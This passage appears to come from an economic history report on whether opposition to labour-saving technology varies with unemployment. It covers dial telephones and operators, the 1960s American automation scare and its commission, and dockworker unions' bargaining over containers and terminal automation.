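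Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 telephone operators from one census to the next. They used family trees from a genealogy website, because women usually changed their names at marriage and so drop out of ordinary census matching. They compared the operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators whose cities had switched to dial service were less likely to be working, and those who were working were about 11 percentage points less likely to be in the same job. They were also about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Older operators did worst. The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities and published the results in 1933. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work elsewhere, many at lower pay after a spell of unemployment.

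Younger women who entered the labour market afterwards fared much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Feigenbaum and Gross could not rule out wage changes of up to 10% in either direction, so some of these women may have earned less than they would have as operators.

The exception is the cities that the early Depression hit hardest. There, the switch to dial did reduce young women's employment, and the reduction was larger where the local slump was worse. This is the most relevant result for the claim about timing, and it supports the premise that the same machine does more harm when work is scarce. It is close to an estimate of *d*, the interaction between adoption and tightness, but it measures jobs lost instead of backlash. AT&T may have tended to switch cities where jobs were growing, which would make dial look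 less harmful than it was, but the results did not change when Feigenbaum and Gross controlled for expected local employment growth.

The extra harm does not seem to have produced extra resistance. The most famous protest against dial telephones came from the US Senate. In May 1930 it passed, without objection, a resolution by Carter Glass of Virginia ordering the telephone company to remove the dial sets from the Senate's offices within 30 days. The resolution covered only the Senate's own telephones, although *An Era of Investigations*, a Senate history timeline, describes the episode as an attempt to ban dial phones. Glass only hoped that the company would take the hint about the rest of Washington. He complained that senators now had to "perform the duties of telephone operators", and another senator objected that dialling took both hands and good light. Some younger members liked the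 new sets, and the Senate settled for telephones that worked with or without dialling. Unemployment was rising, but the resolution did not mention operators' jobs.

The operators were badly placed to resist. Company-controlled unions had replaced their independent ones in the early 1920s. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where operators had unionized by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to switch by 1940, other things equal, though they doubt that unions mattered much by then. Operators also left quickly, at a rate of up to 40% a year. At that rate, if everyone had been equally likely to leave, a company with three years' notice could have shed nearly 80% of its operators without dismissing anyone. In practice the long-serving women were the least likely to leave, which is probably why they suffered most.

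The national total of operators also made the losses hard to see. A 1937 newspaper article by Wilfred Owen reported that it rose from 190,000 in 1921 to 249,000 in 1930, while dial grew from under 3% of the Bell system to 32%. Owen took some examples from the Machinery Institute, which had an interest in defending machines, but his 1930 total is plausible, since Historic New England's *Women's History Month 2025* (2025) gives an estimate of 235,000 women operators that year. Calls more than doubled over the same period.

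Dial reduced the need for operators even though their total number rose. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) estimated that dial cut the number of operators needed by about two-thirds, and that a third of American telephones had dial service by the end of 1930. If dial telephones would otherwise have needed as many operators per telephone as manual ones, the country had about 22%, or some 70,000, fewer operators than an all-manual system would have required. In Jerome's terms, nearly all of that displacement was constructive at the national level, but it was actual in a city like Lawrence, Massachusetts, which switched in December 1924. Lowell, a similar town 10 miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

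### War production and the question of blame

In his State of the Union address of January 1940, Roosevelt still spoke of a surplus of labour that industrial efficiency had created. Within a couple of years the government was looking for workers. Bix dates the change in attitudes to around 1940, when the international crisis began to turn labour-saving machines from a threat into an asset. The country needed weapons quickly, so it was now useful for a machine to free a worker for another job.

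The dial system did not benefit from this change of mood because wartime limits on copper nearly halted AT&T's installations during the worst labour shortage of the century. The number of operators was still growing, and *Telephone Operators*, a page on the engineering history site ETHW, puts the peak at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s. Labour shortages may increase employers' demand for machines, but employers also need the materials to build them.

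Machines certainly cost some people their jobs, but two contemporary estimates attributed only a minority of 1930s unemployment to mechanization. The Econlib excerpts from Bix describe a cotton planter who bought tractors and got rid of 130 of his 160 sharecropping families. They also report that at least 56,000 cigar-making jobs disappeared between 1921 and 1935, partly because of rolling machines and partly because people smoked fewer cigars. Meredith Givens, who weighed the evidence at the time, thought that mechanization accounted for at most 10 to 15% of joblessness and blamed the rest on "idle machines rather than the busy machines". Roosevelt said in 1935 that a return to 1929 production would give jobs to about 80% of the unemployed. That leaves about a fifth for mechanization to explain, and some of that fifth must have come from growth in the working population.

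Later evidence also points to weak demand. Alexopoulos and Cohen measured new technology by the number of technical books published in the United States each year, reasoning that publishers bring out manuals when a product reaches the market. Between 1909 and 1949, employment tended to rise after an increase in new technology, and electrical and automotive innovations had the largest effect. Leaving out the unusual years from 1934 to 1939 made little difference. A book count is an indirect measure, and an average over 40 years could conceal harm to particular trades. The war is a simpler test. A surge of orders employed millions of workers within about three years, which should not have been possible if machines had made them permanently unnecessary. However, the armed forces also took millions of men out of the civilian labour market.

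If machines had caused most of the joblessness, the alarm of the 1930s would be a delayed reaction to the mechanization of the 1920s, postponed by a tight job market. If the slump was the main cause, as seems likely, people were largely wrong to blame machines, and the Depression is better evidence for *c* (the effect of slack on its own) than for *d*. It does not rule out *d*, because technical progress was also fast in the later 1930s, so adoption and unemployment were high together.

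The two readings also differ on what would calm the demands for restriction. If machines are the cause, displaced workers need retraining or compensation even after the economy recovers. If the slump is the cause, recovery should be enough, and after 1940 it largely was. But recovery did not end the argument for good. The New York Times used "technological unemployment" in 61 articles in the 1960s, almost as many as in the 1940s, although unemployment was a small fraction of its Depression level.

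## The American automation scare, 1955 to 1966

Americans began to worry about machines again in the 1950s, now under the name "automation". The word covered computers, motors that corrected their own position, and equipment that moved materials without human help, all of which manufacturers were adapting from wartime uses. Parker (2022) found in *Adapt or Resist?* that the word's frequency in American books rose 68-fold between 1950 and 1964. During the scare, unemployment rose, stayed up for years and then fell a long way, so the period can show whether alarm and government action followed the job market.

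### Seven years above 5%

Interest in automation began in a good job market and met little resistance. A congressional subcommittee held nine days of hearings on automation in October 1955. Unemployment averaged 4.4% that year, and among married men it was 2.6% in October, according to FRED's *Unemployment Rate, Married Males, Spouse Present for United States*. The subcommittee reported that "not a single witness" from labour or management had opposed automation.

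Unemployment was about 3% at the end of the Korean War in 1953. It rose in each later recession and never fell all the way back. Kremen, in *MDTA*, a 1974 history for the Department of Labor, notes that the share of the unemployed who had been out of work for 27 weeks or more grew from 7% in 1947 to 11% in 1960. She also quotes Walter Buckingham of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who told Congress that the displaced worker was not fired but was "the one who is not hired." This is Jerome's constructive displacement again. It may help explain why the scare produced so little protest, since people whom a factory never hired had no job there to defend and no union to defend it.

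The table below lists the main events alongside unemployment rates. The monthly rates for 1959 to 1966 come from the economics blog Conversable Economist, the rate for 1969 from *Employment and Unemployment Developments, February 1969* (1969), and the annual averages from FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*.

| Date | Unemployment | Event |
|---|---|---|
| October 1955 | 4.4% (year) | First congressional hearings on automation |
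| 1956 | 4.1% (year) | Senate passes aid for depressed areas, House does not |
| 1958 | 6.8% (year) | Congress passes the aid, Eisenhower vetoes it |
| June 1959 | 5.0% | Recovery between two recessions |
| 1960 | 5.5% (year) | Eisenhower vetoes the aid again |
| May 1961 | 7.1% | Kennedy signs the aid and proposes a retraining act |
| March 1962 | 5.5% (year) | Kennedy signs the retraining act |
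| March 1964 | 5.2% (year) | "Triple Revolution" memorandum |
| August 1964 | 5.0% | Johnson signs the law creating an automation commission |
| February 1966 | 3.8% | The commission reports |
| February 1969 | 3.3% | Lowest rate since the Korean War |

The bill to help depressed areas comes closest to a controlled comparison, because its content changed little in six years. Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois introduced it in July 1955 for places that had lost their coal mines or textile mills. It offered loans to new industries, money for public facilities, and retraining. In 1956, when the economy was strong, it died in a House committee. It passed both houses in the recession of 1958, but Eisenhower vetoed it as too expensive and too intrusive on local government. Unemployment was the chief issue in that autumn's elections, in which the Democrats gained 12 Senate seats and 49 House seats.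 Congress passed the bill again in 1960, and Eisenhower vetoed it again. Kennedy, who had spent almost a month of his campaign in West Virginia talking about the vetoes, signed it on 1 May 1961, when unemployment was close to its peak. The slump was enough to get the bill through Congress, but it became law only after the president changed too.

### Retraining

The Manpower Development and Training Act dealt with automation more directly. Kennedy announced it to Congress on 25 May 1961. That February, Time had run an article called "The Automation Jobless", in which one expert ranked automation as the country's second most important problem, after peace. The bill passed the Senate by 60 votes to 31 and the House by 354 to 62. It offered training to unemployed people, and heads of families with work experience could draw an allowance for up to 52 weeks while training.

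Unions did not lead the campaign for retraining. Kremen reports that they gave it a low priority because they thought the economy needed more spending, and that they became active only when the Labor Department and the education authorities began fighting over who would run the programme. The idea came largely from Pennsylvania, which had trained unemployed people since 1952. A state official there drafted the first version of the bill in the offices of the vocational teachers' association. Liberals liked retraining because it helped people in trouble, and conservatives liked it because it might shorten the unemployment rolls. Neither the retraining act nor the depressed-areas act slowed or taxed automation, so they are better described as compensation than as backlash.

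The U.S. Department of Labor's *Eras of the New Frontier and the Great Society 1961-1969* traces both acts to a widespread fear that automation would create massive and permanent unemployment. Congress later extended the retraining act to other groups, such as high-school dropouts, according to CLASP's *Workforce Timeline*.

### The Triple Revolution

The most radical statement of the scare came in March 1964, when unemployment had already fallen by almost two points from its peak. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Johnson a memorandum on upheavals in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", meaning the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that machines would soon produce almost everything with little human labour, and that the country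 would be unable to distribute this abundance because most people could buy goods only if they had a job.

The committee offered three main pieces of evidence. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the post-war average. Private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962 through its own efforts. The official count of 4 million unemployed left out people who had given up looking for work, and the committee put the true number above 8 million. The committee wanted to break the link between jobs and income, not slow down automation, and its programme included a guaranteed income for everyone.

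Life (1964) called the committee "a group of far-out thinkers". The White House replied politely that the president had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change. Senator Jacob Javits and others had proposed one in July 1963, in a resolution that cited "the current level of general unemployment". Several rival bills followed, and they appear in the U.S. Senate hearings *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). When Johnson signed the final version on 19 August 1964, unemployment was 5.0%, the same as in June 1959.

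The alarm over automation matched the length of the period of high unemployment better than its depth, and did not follow the unemployment rate month by month. Books used the word "automation" most often in 1964, three years after unemployment peaked, and by then the main union federation's weekly newspaper was mentioning it on almost one page in three. Average unemployment was above 5% in every year from 1958 to 1964, and because it stayed high even when business recovered, people suspected a cause other than the business cycle.

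### Weak demand or structural change

Economists disagreed about the cause of unemployment. Some blamed too little spending by consumers, firms and government. Others, the structuralists, argued that technology and the movement of industry had left the unemployed with the wrong skills or in the wrong places. Both sides accepted that machines displaced particular workers, but they expected different results from a tax cut. The structuralists expected employers to use the extra money to compete for the same skilled workers, prices to rise, and unemployment to stay near 5%.

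Politicians did not divide neatly along the same line. Eisenhower's advisers preferred general growth to special help for particular places, which was one reason for the vetoes. Union leaders also blamed weak demand, but wanted more government spending to fix it. According to The American Interest, Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, began between the two camps and moved towards the structuralists as factory jobs kept disappearing. In *Confronting Automation*, McGee describes how the Johnson administration asked economists for authoritative guidance and received contradictory advice.

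The new commission sided mainly with the demand camp. Its 14 members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and Thomas Watson of IBM. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) rests on an accounting rule that can be written as follows:

change in unemployment rate ≈ labour-force growth + productivity growth − fall in hours worked − output growth

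From 1953 to 1960, output grew by 2.4% a year. The commission calculated that another 0.4 points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising. Over seven years that shortfall adds up to 2.8 points, close to the rise in unemployment from about 3% to 5.5%.

The same rule can test whether productivity growth had suddenly sped up. The labour force grew by 1.5% a year and hours fell by 0.3 to 0.4%, so output growth of 2.8% would have held unemployment steady only if productivity grew by about 1.7% a year. That is well below the post-war trend. The commission described productivity growth in the late 1950s as unusually fast, but its totals for 1953 to 1960 do not support this. The test is not conclusive, because weak sales can also hold down output per hour when firms keep staff they are not fully using.

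The commission found no technological break by other measures either. Annual growth in output per hour in the private economy had risen from about 2% before 1945 to 3.2% afterwards, but outside farming it had risen only from 2% to 2.5%. A major discovery still took around 14 years to reach commercial use and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy. In a survey of the 36 largest industries, the commission's researchers expected no automation in 16 of them over the next decade. Jason Resnikoff's *Labor's End* (2022) goes further, treating automation as an ideology of industrial progress rather than a particular technology. If adoption was as limited as the survey indicated, much of the alarm was about machines that few workers had encountered.

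The fall in unemployment is the best evidence for the demand camp. After Congress cut taxes in early 1964, unemployment fell from 5.4% to about 4% by the time the commission finished its work, and to 3.3% by early 1969. People whom the structuralists had thought unemployable found jobs within a few years, while computers continued to spread.

The test was not clean, because the government was using both camps' remedies, retraining workers as well as cutting taxes. The commission credited fiscal policy with the fall in unemployment to 4%, but the Vietnam War also helped to lower the rate, through military orders and the draft. Inflation was becoming a worry by 1966, as the structuralists had predicted, although at a much lower rate of unemployment than they had expected. The structuralists had a stronger case about particular places and trades. Coal mining lost 46% of its jobs between 1947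 and 1954, and even after two years of rapid recovery, factories had 700,000 fewer production jobs than at the end of the Korean War. The commission accepted this, writing that "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the commission had avoided the hard question. The number of American horses grew until 1910, when there were about 20 million. A commission on horse employment sitting in 1907 could have projected steady growth, but no amount of government spending would have stopped tractors from replacing the horses. The reviewer argued that a machine able to do nearly everything a worker does can permanently reduce labour's share of income, which makes the problem one of distribution. The boom of the late 1960s does not refute that argument, because the machines of the 1960s were not that capable.

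### The commission's advice and what became of it

Despite its calm diagnosis, the commission recommended large changes. It wanted the government to hire people who could not find other work and to guarantee a minimum family income. It asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which poor families would receive money from the tax authorities instead of paying it. It also proposed 14 years of free public education, a national computer system for matching people to jobs, and a permanent programme to help families who had to move for work. Howard Bowen, the chairman, wrote that nobody should think of "deliberately slowing down" technology. Philip Sporn, an electricity executive on the commission, argued that helping people displaced by technology would reduce resistance to change.

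By then, Bowen acknowledged, unemployment had fallen and people were worried about inflation, but he insisted that the recommendations still stood. Reuther and four other members regretted that the report lacked a "tone of urgency". According to The American Interest, the debate ended "almost in an instant" as unemployment dropped and Vietnam and civil rights took over the news.

Job training and aid to distressed areas continued, but both had begun before the commission met. Congress never made the government an employer of last resort or guaranteed every family an income. It did fund a temporary programme of public jobs in 1971, when unemployment averaged 6.0%. An income floor came closest to passing in 1970, when the House approved President Nixon's welfare plan but the Senate did not, though that debate was more about welfare than automation. War spending and the decade's other conflicts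 also left less room for expensive reforms, so low unemployment was probably only one reason for inaction. Still, the timing suggests that unemployment mattered. Congress passed its two main laws within about a year of the peak in unemployment, whereas the more ambitious proposals came out when employers were short of workers and mostly failed.

Like the Depression, the scare is better evidence for *c*, the effect of slack on its own, than for *d*, because alarm faded when jobs returned even though adoption continued. The American Interest adds that automation took a heavier toll on factories after the 1973–74 recession, when the debate had mostly ended and politicians blamed Japan instead.

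### Why some unions fought and others did not

Most of the real resistance took place between unions and employers, and the unemployment rate explains much less of it. Parker compares the American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations (AFL-CIO), formed in 1955, and its industrial unions with the typographers who set type for New York's newspapers. He argues that the mix of occupations in a union determines its stance on automation.

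Workers whose tasks a machine will take over usually oppose it. Other workers in the plant have less to gain from a fight, and they may benefit if the machine raises the firm's profits or removes dirty work. Union leaders tend to follow the typical member because they need votes to stay in office. An industrial union represents every kind of job in a plant, and most of its members will keep their jobs when any one machine arrives. If its leaders fight and lose, the members who wanted the fight will be gone, and those who did not want it will still vote. Such leaders do better to accept the machine and bargain for help for the workers it displaces. A craft union represents one occupation, so a machine that threatens one member threatens nearly all of them, and its leaders have a strong reason to fight.

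The AFL-CIO behaved as the theory predicts. Its president, George Meany, said in 1956 that "labor welcomes these technological changes". In bargaining, the unions asked for advance notice, severance pay, early retirement and staff cuts made by not replacing people who left. Over time they put more weight on national legislation, which would shift the cost from employers to the public. Parker searched the federation's archives and found no change in its acceptance of automation between 1954 and 1969. He found that leaders spoke and acted as though members' interests were divided, but he could not show directly that members pressed them to take this line.

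The typographers, in Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, held out for more than two decades against two techniques that threatened them. Teletypesetting ran the typecasting machines from punched tape, which newspapers could buy ready-made from news agencies. Phototypesetting eliminated metal type. A 1948 agreement barred New York papers from using substitute processes except during a strike. Until the ban ended in 1955, no teletypesetter was running in the composing rooms of the city's daily newspapers, although about 3,000 were in use elsewhere in the country.

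The union then won control over the new work and made it expensive. Under a 1961 agreement, a paper that wanted teletypesetters had to train twice as many operators as it needed, in a 70-week course at full pay. Even this deal won only 51.7% approval from members. A strike that began in December 1962, partly over ready-made tape, stopped the city's daily papers for 114 days. In 1965 the union gained a veto over new automated equipment, which members approved by 442 votes to 28. It defended the veto with "chapel meetings" that stopped work in the composing rooms, for up to 15 hours of each working day at the Daily News in 1967. The Long Island Star-Journal argued that it could not survive without automation, and it closed permanently when the union struck in 1968.

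The resistance ended in 1974. The Daily News had brought in phototypesetting machines that non-members could run, and when the typographers walked out, the other newspaper unions crossed their picket line. The union settled after 16 days. Publishers could now automate freely, and every regular printer and substitute got a job for life or a bonus of up to $15,000 for retiring early. Members approved the deal by 1,009 to 41. It protected them, but their union would eventually die out because it would have no new members.

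Parker's comparison has weaknesses, which he partly concedes. Industrial unions are also larger and less skilled than craft unions, and a national federation that issues pamphlets differs from a local that bargains over particular machines. At least one craft union also does not fit easily. Time's *Farewell to Loom Wrecking* profiles Edward Swayduck, a lithographers' leader who promoted automation because he had seen each new printing technique bring his members more jobs at higher pay. This case is compatible with Parker's theory, under which a craft union may accept a machine if most members expect to keep working. But their expectations depend on demand for their product and skills, so economic conditions still affect whether the union accepts the machine.

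National unemployment cannot explain why the two sides in Parker's comparison behaved differently, since they faced the same rate. Neither changed its stance as the rate moved between 3.5% and 6.8%. The AFL-CIO did not turn against machines in the slumps of 1958 and 1961, as it should have if slumps made unions hostile to them. How much it wanted from the federal government did change with unemployment.

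The boom did not weaken the typographers' opposition to automation either. They won their veto in 1965, when unemployment averaged 4.5%, and kept it in 1967, when unemployment averaged 3.8%. This is what the leverage argument predicts, although one union local is weak evidence. A tight national job market also did little to help typesetters, because every newspaper was buying, or wanted to buy, the same machines. They stopped resisting when they were offered a guarantee against losing their jobs, and American dockworkers made similar deals over the shipping container in the same years.

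## Containers on the docks, 1956 to the 2020s

Before the container, dockworkers loaded most freight piece by piece. Men on the quay piled sacks, barrels and crates onto slings or pallets, a winch lifted each load aboard, and men in the hold packed it tightly so it would not shift at sea. Container shipping began in the United States in 1956. Workers inland now pack goods into a steel box, which a crane moves between truck and ship in one lift. According to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, which draws on a book co-written by an officer of the Pacific dockworkers' union, containers cut the dock labour needed for one ship by 92%, from 11,088 hours to about 850.

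The docks are a good test of the claim about timing because the Atlantic and Pacific coasts of the United States got the same technology in the same national economy but had different unions. They also show that the national unemployment rate can be a poor guide to conditions in one trade. Employers traditionally hired dockworkers by the day and wanted enough men on hand for the busiest days, so a port could have surplus labour even during a boom.

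### The Pacific agreement

Dockworkers on the Pacific coast belonged to the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges. After a long and violent strike in 1934, the union won hiring halls that gave first choice of work to whoever had worked the fewest hours. *Hitting the Bricks* (Turnbull and Sapsford, 2001) counts more than 30 major strikes and well over 1,000 local stoppages on the coast between 1934 and 1948.

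The conflict eased after a 95-day strike in 1948. National unemployment was below 4% that year, but the docks had far fewer jobs than in wartime because shipping between the two American coasts had shrunk. The hiring halls spread the loss across all members. Turnbull and Sapsford think these conditions persuaded union leaders and ordinary members to change course. The employers gave the union full control of the hiring halls, and the union agreed to keep working while disputes went through a grievance procedure.

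By 1957 trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo, and the union's leaders feared that the government would intervene if dock work stayed expensive. Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979) reports that they decided informally to let employers "buy out the property rights" that dockworkers held in their work rules. *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, on the San Francisco local history site FoundSF, describes the union as isolated from the rest of the labour movement and says its leaders expected piecemeal resistance to machines to end in a showdown.

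The two sides signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement on 18 October 1960. It let employers introduce any labour-saving device, provided they kept the work safe and did not give individual workers an onerous workload. Employers no longer had to hire men they did not need. The minimum crew in the hold fell from eight to four, and the old limit of 2,100 pounds per sling load lapsed wherever the method of work had changed. Dockworkers also lost the right to unload pallets onto the dock and restack the goods before loading them on the ship.

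In return, under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The payments fell by up to $13,650 for each day the union stopped work in breach of the agreement. A fully registered man could collect up to $7,920 on retirement, on top of his pension. If work ran short, the two sides could order men to retire early on $320 a month.

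The fund also guaranteed registered men 35 hours' pay a week if new methods caused a shortage of work, but not if the cause was "a drop in tonnage due to a decline in economic activity". The contract between the union and the employers therefore distinguished between work lost to machines and work lost to weak demand, a distinction economists in Washington were debating at the time.

The guarantee was never used. According to employer figures cited by Keesling, Pacific cargo rose from 19.9 million to 31.2 million tons between 1960 and 1966, while working hours rose from 23.8 million to 26.7 million. At the 1960 rate of output per hour, the 1966 cargo would have needed about 37 million hours. The new methods had therefore displaced more than 10 million hours of work a year, but nearly all of this was constructive displacement, in Jerome's sense, because growing trade more than replaced the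 lost hours. In 1966 the union asked to drop the guarantee, and the two sides divided the unused money among the eligible men, who each received $1,223, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1971).

Some younger members called the 1960 deal an "old man's contract", and men who handled sacks found the work harder. FoundSF's *B Men and Automation* reports that 42% voted against the 1966 renewal.

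Hours then fell by about a quarter between 1966 and 1970, while tonnage rose by another quarter. By 1977 the ports were handling nearly three times the cargo of 1960 in half the hours. The union's leaders admitted they had underestimated how fast containers would spread. They also had not expected other workers, mainly members of the Teamsters union, to pack and unpack containers at depots just outside the docks.

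The ILWU struck on 1 July 1971, in a year when national unemployment averaged 6.0%. It wanted the container work, a new pay guarantee, higher wages and limits on employers' use of permanent crane drivers who bypassed the hiring hall. A court injunction interrupted the strike, which lasted 134 days in all. Members won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week, funded by a charge of $1 a ton on containers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. *Mechanizing the Waterfront* (2024) concludes that the union had little leverage and that the strike did little to settle who controlled the pace of mechanization.

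### The Atlantic guarantee

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represented dockworkers from Maine to Texas, strongly resisted automation (Levinson 2012, *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*). In New York, its largest port, nearly 40,000 men had at one time competed for about 17,000 jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics traces the port's restrictive rules to earlier periods of unemployment.

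David Stowe, who directed a Labor Department study of the Atlantic and Gulf ports, described these rules in *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement*. On some piers, an employer with one car to load had to hire an automobile checker for eight hours and could not give him any other checking to do. The standard gang had 20 men, eight of them on the dock, where most operations needed only two. Many piers let the employer move four of the other six into the hold, but some did not, which left all six idle.

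In 1962 the New York employers demanded smaller work gangs, and the union refused to discuss anything else until they withdrew the demand. The resulting strike closed every port on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, although gang size was not a problem in most of them. A board appointed by President Kennedy ended the strike by proposing a two-year contract and the study that Stowe ran.

The next negotiations produced a bargain much like the Pacific one, but with far more trouble. The union agreed to cut the gang from 20 men to 17 by October 1967. In return, the employers guaranteed 1,600 hours' pay a year to every man who had worked at least 700 hours in a qualifying year. New York's members rejected their leaders' deal, went on strike, and then accepted the same terms in a second vote in early 1965. After another strike, mainly over containers, the guarantee rose to 2,080 hours from April 1969,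 or 40 hours a week all year. Levinson notes that in 2005 a tax on containers was still funding payments to New York dockworkers whom the technology had supposedly displaced.

The Pacific coast's plan encouraged older men to retire, while New York's encouraged them to stay. Under the Pacific contract of 1966, a man who qualified for the full $13,000 retirement benefit lost $83.33 of it for each month he stayed at work, up to $3,000. In New York, the most senior men could draw the guaranteed income while rarely working. Turnbull and Sapsford put the cost of New York's guarantee at more than $20 million a year, compared with $6 million to $8 million for the Pacific plan of 1972.

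### Why the coasts differed

National unemployment cannot explain the difference, since both unions faced the same rate. Leadership explains some of it. Bridges could persuade his members to accept a difficult bargain, and from 1952 he dealt with an employers' leader, Paul St. Sure, who preferred concessions to confrontation. The ILA negotiated through a committee of about 100 members, and its New York locals could reject what their leaders had agreed to. But neither coast was inherently peaceful or militant. For much of the period from 1911 to 1948, New York settled its contracts without strikes while the Pacific ports were in turmoil, and after 1948 the pattern reversed.

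Bargaining structure also mattered. The Pacific coast had a single contract, so no port there could take cargo from another by paying less. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, New York settled wages and pensions first, and the other ports then hurried to sign without resolving their own disputes. The union would keep every port closed until the last one had settled. Stowe thought this arrangement made strikes almost inevitable. Because wages and work rules varied between ports, New York also lost traffic to cheaper competitors, which raised the cost of the guarantee per ton and drove away more traffic.

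On the Pacific coast, the union and the employers jointly controlled who could register as a dockworker, and the hiring halls divided the work equally, so members could expect a fair share of whatever work was left. New York hired by seniority, and a man's seniority counted only in his own part of the port. Many older men preferred to draw their guaranteed income at a declining pier than move to a container terminal, so some of the port's busiest berths were short of dockworkers even though the port as a whole had too many.

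Port growth helped the Pacific settlement last by making it easier for employers to keep their promises. Air Freight News (2023) credits the 1960 agreement with enabling Pacific ports to benefit from growing trade with Asia, which Atlantic ports missed because their union resisted. That is probably only half right, since Asian trade was growing for its own reasons and itself helped sustain the agreement. The Pacific evidence therefore supports the claim that displacement causes less conflict while work is expanding, but growth cannot explain why the ILWU signed. In 1960 its leaders expected jobs to disappear, and unemployment was 5.5%.

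### Britain and Rotterdam

British dockworkers had a much tighter national labour market. Registered unemployment was about 1.5% to 2.5% for most of the 1960s, yet Turnbull and Sapsford report more than 100 dock strikes a year from 1956 to 1966 and 250 a year from 1967 to 1972. Most were small and short, and many concerned pay rates or safety rather than machines. Even so, British ports lost more than 2.1% of working hours to disputes between 1966 and 1970, about nine times the Pacific figure of 0.24%.

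Part of the problem dated from just after the Second World War, when the National Dock Labour Scheme reserved dock work for registered men and guaranteed them a low minimum income in return for regular attendance and discipline. Many dockworkers preferred casual hiring, especially when trade was busy, because they could choose their employer and their cargo. By the early 1950s almost a quarter of the registered workforce appeared before disciplinary committees each year. This fits the leverage argument, since men with plenty of work could more easily refuse orders.

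In September 1967 Britain made registered dockworkers permanent employees, after promising that modernization would cause no redundancies. Containers made the promise impossible to keep, and London introduced its first redundancy scheme in 1968. A national strike in 1972 ended with an agreement that there would be no compulsory redundancies and that men from bankrupt firms would move to other port employers.

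The settlement protected individual dockworkers but weakened the ports. Employers could shed staff only by paying men to leave voluntarily. When a firm failed under the cost, its surplus workers moved to the surviving firms' payrolls, and some of those firms then failed too. International shipping lines were reluctant to invest in ports covered by the scheme. New equipment often went to Felixstowe and Dover, which were outside it. Ships increasingly unloaded British cargo at Rotterdam or Antwerp, and smaller vessels carried it across to Britain.

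The worst years of conflict do not fit the leverage prediction. Unemployment rose between 1967 and 1972 and had reached nearly 4% by the time of the national strike. If dockworkers' power had come mainly from scarce labour, strikes should have become less common, but they more than doubled. Containers and the end of casual hiring arrived in the same years and probably explain most of the increase. Plentiful jobs elsewhere did not prevent conflict on the docks in the 1960s either. A man who left for a factory gave up a registration that only the docks recognized, and lost his claim to some well-paid work.

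In Rotterdam, a shortage of workers seems to have reduced conflict because it led employers to provide the job security that dockworkers elsewhere had to strike for. Labour was so scarce in the 1950s and 1960s that 40 to 50% of the port's dockworkers left each year, and employers responded by offering permanent jobs. By the mid-1960s, shortly before containers arrived, more than two-thirds of the men had them. Shipping lines invested readily, and nearly all the time lost to strikes in the 1970s came from two unofficial stoppages, of two weeks in 1970 and four weeks in 1979.

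Turnbull and Sapsford themselves put more weight on institutions than on the job market. Antwerp hired its dockworkers casually but paid them most of their basic wage when there was no work, and a permanent committee settled disputes at any hour while work continued. The port had only four disputes involving dockworkers from 1951 to 1999.

### Driverless cranes and trucks

Since adopting containers, port operators have automated the cranes and vehicles that move them. Rotterdam's dockworkers stopped the port for 24 hours on 7 January 2016 to protest automation plans, and held several more strikes over the following months. Parker describes the deal they accepted that July, which let the plans proceed in exchange for job guarantees into 2020. Dutch unemployment was roughly 6 to 7% that year.

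On the US Pacific coast, the ILWU's 2008 contract explicitly recognized employers' right to automate, and the employers cited it in the *PMA Summary Letter to Los Angeles Board of Harbor Commissioners* (2019). The union tried to recover some of what it had conceded in the 2022–2023 negotiations. The tentative deal of June 2023, when unemployment was 3.6%, raised pay by 32% and fixed the number of mechanics at automated terminals. Employers refused to assign more workers to certain equipment at ordinary terminals, according to S&P Global (2023).

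A month later Harold Daggett, the ILA's president, told his union's convention that dockworkers would "fight against automation of the maritime industry". He showed a video claiming that automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had led to the loss of about 600 jobs. Maersk, which owns one of them, pointed out that the number of dockworkers paid in those ports had risen from 7,331 in 2019 to 7,550 in 2022. Neither figure settles how automation affected employment. The employers' count includes anyone who worked as little as one hour, and automation may have prevented some jobs from being created.

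The ILA struck from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, when unemployment was 4.1%. Its members ratified a six-year contract early in 2025, with nearly 99% in favour. *What Price for Labor Peace on the Docks?* (Bowman 2025) reports that the contract raises wages by 62% and bars equipment "devoid of human interaction", which rules out the driverless trucks and cranes already working in some Pacific terminals. Employers may install semi-automated cranes if they add one job for each new machine. The head of one terminal company said the higher pay would make it easier to attract workers, as one would expect in a tight market. Another executive's reason, that a stoppage could shut down a global shipping network, had little to do with unemployment.

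### Does scarce labour help workers restrict machines?

If the leverage prediction is right, dock unions should win limits on machines when unemployment is low and settle for compensation when it is high. The table lists the main settlements alongside the national unemployment rate.

| Settlement | Unemployment | Limits on machines | Pay or job security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific, 1960 | 5.5% | Union gives up most limits | $29 million fund, 35-hour guarantee |
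| New York, 1965 | 4.5% | Gang cut from 20 to 17 | 1,600 hours' pay a year |
| Pacific, 1966 | 3.8% | Union gives up more limits | $34.5 million over five years |
| New York, 1969 | 3.5% | Containers continue to spread | 2,080 hours' pay a year |
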